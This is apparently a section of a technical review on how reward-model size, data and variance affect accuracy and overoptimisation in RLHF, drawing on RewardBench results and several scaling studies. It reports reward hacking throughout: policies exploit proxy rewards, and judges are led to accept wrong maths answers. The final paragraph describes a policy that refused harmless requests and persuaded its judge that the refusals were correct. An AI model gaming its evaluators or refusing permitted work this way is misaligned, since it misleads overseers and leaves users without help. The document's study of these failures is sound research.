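Model size alone was a poor guide to accuracy in the 2025 ranking by Malik and colleagues. The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B led with 84.1, while INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from another group, scored 76.5. Within the Skywork series, going from 4 to 8 billion parameters on Qwen3 raised the score from 75.5 to 78.4. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama-based model scored 5.7 points higher than the Qwen3-based one, about twice the gain from doubling the size.

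Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.1 Instruct at two sizes. The larger had almost nine times as many parameters but scored only 3.3 points higher. The table compares these two models with the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the Skywork series, using the scores Liu and colleagues reported for the Skywork models.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Malik and colleagues, 8 billion | Malik and colleagues, 70 billion | Skywork Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Skywork Qwen3, 8 billion |
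|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 74.3 | 81.3 | 58.2 | 79.8 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 41.9 | 40.0 | 49.1 |
| Maths | 61.7 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 | 84.4 | 94.0 |
| Staying on topic | 90.7 | 86.5 | 79.4 | 96.4 |
| Several right answers | 76.4 | 88.3 | 34.0 | 72.9 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.1 | 61.3 | 78.2 |

Both pairs improved on factual accuracy, maths and questions with several right answers, but the Llama pair got slightly worse in the other three domains. In maths, the Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters beat the Llama model with 70 billion, another sign of the Qwen family's strength in maths.

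### Could the benchmarks exaggerate the gains?

Scores can also rise because the test resembles the training data. Liu and colleagues drew their comparisons from more than 40 public sources, and many benchmarks reuse public prompts. Larger networks usually memorise more of their training data, so any overlap could exaggerate the benefit of size.

RewardBench 2 reduces this risk because about 70% of its prompts come from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which may mean that those developers had tuned their models to the original. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on newer benchmarks. Of the 20 models with the highest RewardBench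 scores, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

New prompts do not remove the problem entirely, since the responses still come from well-known language models whose style may also appear in the training data. But overlap cannot easily explain the gap between the Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are the same size and were trained on the same comparisons.

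### Is the gain from size or from pretraining?

A larger backbone has usually also learned more in pretraining. The Anthropic models come closest to controlling for this, because Askell and colleagues pretrained every size on the same 400 billion tokens. Even so, the largest model took thousands of times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest and learned more from the same text. Published models from different families may also differ in the amount and quality of their pretraining text.

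None of these scaling studies included reward models trained from scratch. The closest evidence is from Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, where a larger network did not reliably help. But those networks were tiny and scored simulated movements, so the result is weak evidence about language reward models with billions of parameters.

This evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from size and how much from pretraining. Separating the two would require training at least four reward models on the same comparisons: a small and a large one initialised from pretrained weights, and the same two architectures initialised from random weights. If the larger model's lead were the same with and without pretraining, size alone would account for the gain.

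That outcome seems unlikely for language, because comparisons carry little information. Even the 15 million Stack Exchange votes contain at most about 2 megabytes of information. Size and pretraining probably reinforce each other, much as preference model pretraining helped large models more than small ones.

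## Does a larger reward model withstand more optimisation?

A larger reward model usually withstands more optimisation than a smaller one from the same family. The policy's true quality peaks later and higher, but it still declines eventually. The choice of model family can matter as much as size. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that use another model in place of people.

### Why test accuracy misses the problem

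Preference accuracy is averaged over ordinary responses, but optimisation selects the highest-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates most. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it scores 1 bad response in 1,000 above every good one. Only about 0.2% of test pairs include one of these bad responses, so accuracy is still at least 99.8%. If the policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, it picks a bad one 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 responses, it does so 63% of the time.

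*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a small reward model chose among a language model's answers to the question of what is full of holes but still holds water. It chose "A sponge" when given 10 answers and one about a tornado full of sharp debris when given 100. The small model's score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while a much larger reward model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

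### How gold reward rises and falls

Measuring this effect over many prompts required far more judgements than people could supply, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. It labelled pairs of responses from a policy, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained each proxy on 90,000 of these comparisons, starting from a pretrained GPT-3-style model with a scalar head and between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

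Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. With the original policy's gold reward set to 0, the results followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The α term is the initial gain and the β term is the damage from optimising too far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

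For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Halving β to 0.1 doubles both values, to a reward of 2.5 at d = 5.

The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which converts these distances into numbers of samples. The first peak comes at about 1,400 samples per prompt. The second would take about 200 billion, so nobody would reach it. At 1,400 samples, the policy with the lower β already has a gold reward of 1.88, compared with 1.25 for the one with the higher β.

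As the proxies got larger, β fell smoothly under both methods. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy, so the whole benefit of size came from a lower β. The reinforcement learning peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

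Gao and colleagues suggest a different cause for each term. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, some of the optimisation selects responses whose noise happens to be high, rather than better responses. For example, when the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the gold reward rises by about 80% of each gain in proxy reward. This kind of error reduces the gain but never makes the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. The lower β of larger proxies would then mean that they generalise better to unfamiliar responses.

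### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

Training on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, although the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons to pass this threshold, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 did much better.

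Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons give about the same gold reward at n = 1,000, regardless of size. If so, size helps because it lowers the loss, and a smaller reward model with more data could be just as robust. This applies only to proxies that share a design and training recipe.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had about the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy started out better and improved less. This supports using one 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT policies of up to 175 billion parameters, but two policy sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

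The KL penalty kept the policy closer to where it started, much like ending training early, but did not make it better at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward.

Collecting fresh labels should help more than a penalty. If k reward models are trained in turn and each covers an equal share of the distance d, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. This gain is proportional to β, so it should be greatest for the least robust reward models. Larger reward models still help when training is repeated. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), those with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold rewards than those with 70 million.

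### How much can more comparisons buy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.

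The proof treats the reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. It has three parts:

1. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards. Any policy within a KL divergence of K from it can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other response. The policy can at best pick the top one of about 2pM compared responses that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).
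3. A simple method gets close to this limit. One compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking, and picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. Since log √M is half of log M, for large M and K this loses at most a factor of √2. With noisy labels, one can rank responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the gain grows in the same way.

When data is the limit, the gain grows very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies it by √(11.5/9.2), an increase of only about 12%. Doubling the gain achieved with 10,000 comparisons would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow with log M. In best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify up to about ten times as many samples.

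Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies built on Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the peak gold reward.

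For each proxy size, they fitted several curves to results from ten dataset sizes. The table shows the share of variation in peak gold reward that each curve explained with noise-free labels and best-of-n.

| Proxy size | Square root of log M | Square root of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4 billion | 97.2% | 72.1% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter proxy gave a similar result, with 98.9% for the square root of log M. A curve proportional to log M itself did almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%), so the data clearly support slow growth but are weaker evidence for its exact form. The fitted formula also includes a constant, so the measured gain from ten times more data may not be exactly 12%. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a weighting that imitates the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

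In these results, the same law describes all three proxy sizes. The paper also plots the peak gains for each size, but it compares how well the law fits rather than how much the larger proxies gained. The theory has no term for size because its limit applies to any method of learning from the comparisons.

The assumption of independent rewards also leaves out the main reason to use a pretrained backbone. Real responses share features, so a comparison between two of them affects the scores of many others. In the experiment, the proxies improved responses to prompts absent from their training data. The theory represents this generalisation only through p, the overlap between the responses that suit different prompts. A better backbone could therefore increase the gain in ways the formula does not describe. The gold rewards were also not exactly normal, with a distribution skewed towards low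 scores for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

### Do newer models follow the same pattern?

Larger judges also withstood more optimisation in newer experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores. Among judges that scored without reasoning first, larger ones generally delayed overoptimisation and led to a higher peak score from the gold judge. By the end of training, though, every policy earned high scores from the judge it was trained against and much lower ones from the gold judge. A KL penalty did not prevent this.

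Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Making the judge larger helped even when it was bigger than the 4-billion-parameter policy, at least when it answered without written reasoning. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but policies trained against them peaked at a lower gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In one setting, the policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. These results show that a more accurate judge can be worse to train on, though reasoning may not be the cause because the two kinds of judge were trained differently.

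The same trend appears in DPO, where the policy is its own implicit reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. Models with 6.9 billion parameters were less prone to overoptimisation than models with 1 billion, and their implicit rewards depended less on length. Because the policy and reward model grow together in DPO, these results cannot separate the effect of a larger reward model from that of a larger policy.

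Comparisons across model families show that a larger reward model does not always withstand more optimisation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths problems and rewarded them when an ordinary chat model judged their answers correct. The table shows how much more often the judge accepted wrong answers late in the training of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy than at the start. A value of 0 means no increase, and 1 means the judge accepted every wrong answer.

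| Family | Smaller judges | Largest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.98 (1.5 billion), 0.82 (3 billion) | 0.37 (7 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 0.83 (3 billion) | 0.67 (8 billion) |
| OLMo 2 | 0.99 (1 billion) | 0.85 (7 billion) |

The larger judge did better in every family, but the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did no better than the 3-billion-parameter judges from the other two families. A judge's ability to tell the policy's right answers from its wrong ones before training mattered more than its size. The study is small, with two to four runs per pairing, and its judges had no special training as verifiers or reward models.

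### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Training for too long risks overoptimisation, but a reward model can also fail because the policy learns too little from it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced this to low reward variance, which means that the policy's own responses to a prompt get similar scores.

Suppose a policy usually writes one of three responses. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both rank the responses correctly, so they have the same accuracy. But reinforcement learning makes a response more likely according to how far its reward is above average, and the first model's scores are all close to their average. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise either the proxy or the gold reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance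 of the reward model's scores to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained several proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between their scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring their variance on the policy's responses.

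| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |
| ArmoRM's ranking with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% |

The last model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first few passes over the prompts, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the gold reward directly. After the first pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the increase,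 at 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. High variance is also harmful if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not in the gold reward.

The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. Low variance in the scores may also explain why reward models sometimes work badly for training policies from a different family.

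Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it does not have this problem. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, even if the scores are nearly equal. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of policy training. In reinforcement learning, multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not solve the problem, because it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary tests, this scaling did not change the results.

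### Do results with gold reward models apply to people?

Overoptimisation does occur when people judge the outputs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which a policy trained with ordinary PPO had improved after 79 steps but was much worse by step 158, although its proxy reward kept rising.

Less evidence supports the exact curves. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories to predict the gain in human-rated quality as A√K + BK, where K is again the KL divergence. With d = √K, this has the same form as the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, and it predicted held-out ratings better than a formula with only the first term. But they checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.1.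 Choosing the better of two responses already produces a divergence of 0.19, so these ratings cannot confirm where the peak is or how steep the decline becomes.

Gold-reward experiments may also exaggerate the benefit of size. Researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxies because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a limited network to capture fully. But the largest proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiments was half the size of the gold model and had the same architecture, so it could match the gold model more closely than any reward model can match human preferences.

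Shared errors can also hide some of the damage. Reward models with similar pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, and if the gold model also overrates long answers, a policy that writes longer and longer answers will seem to improve. In the sponge example, the small reward model picked an answer about potholes from 30,000 candidates. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge", so the pothole answer counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any difference between the labels and what people want.

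A policy can also learn to exploit the gold model itself. Gao and colleagues expected their formulas might break down once policies could do this, and Liu and colleagues have since observed such exploitation. When they trained policies against judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising. They read the best-scoring policy's responses and found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that persuaded the gold judge the refusals were correct, so the rising scores did not show that overoptimisation had been cured. The gold judge still gave these responses high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to catch them.
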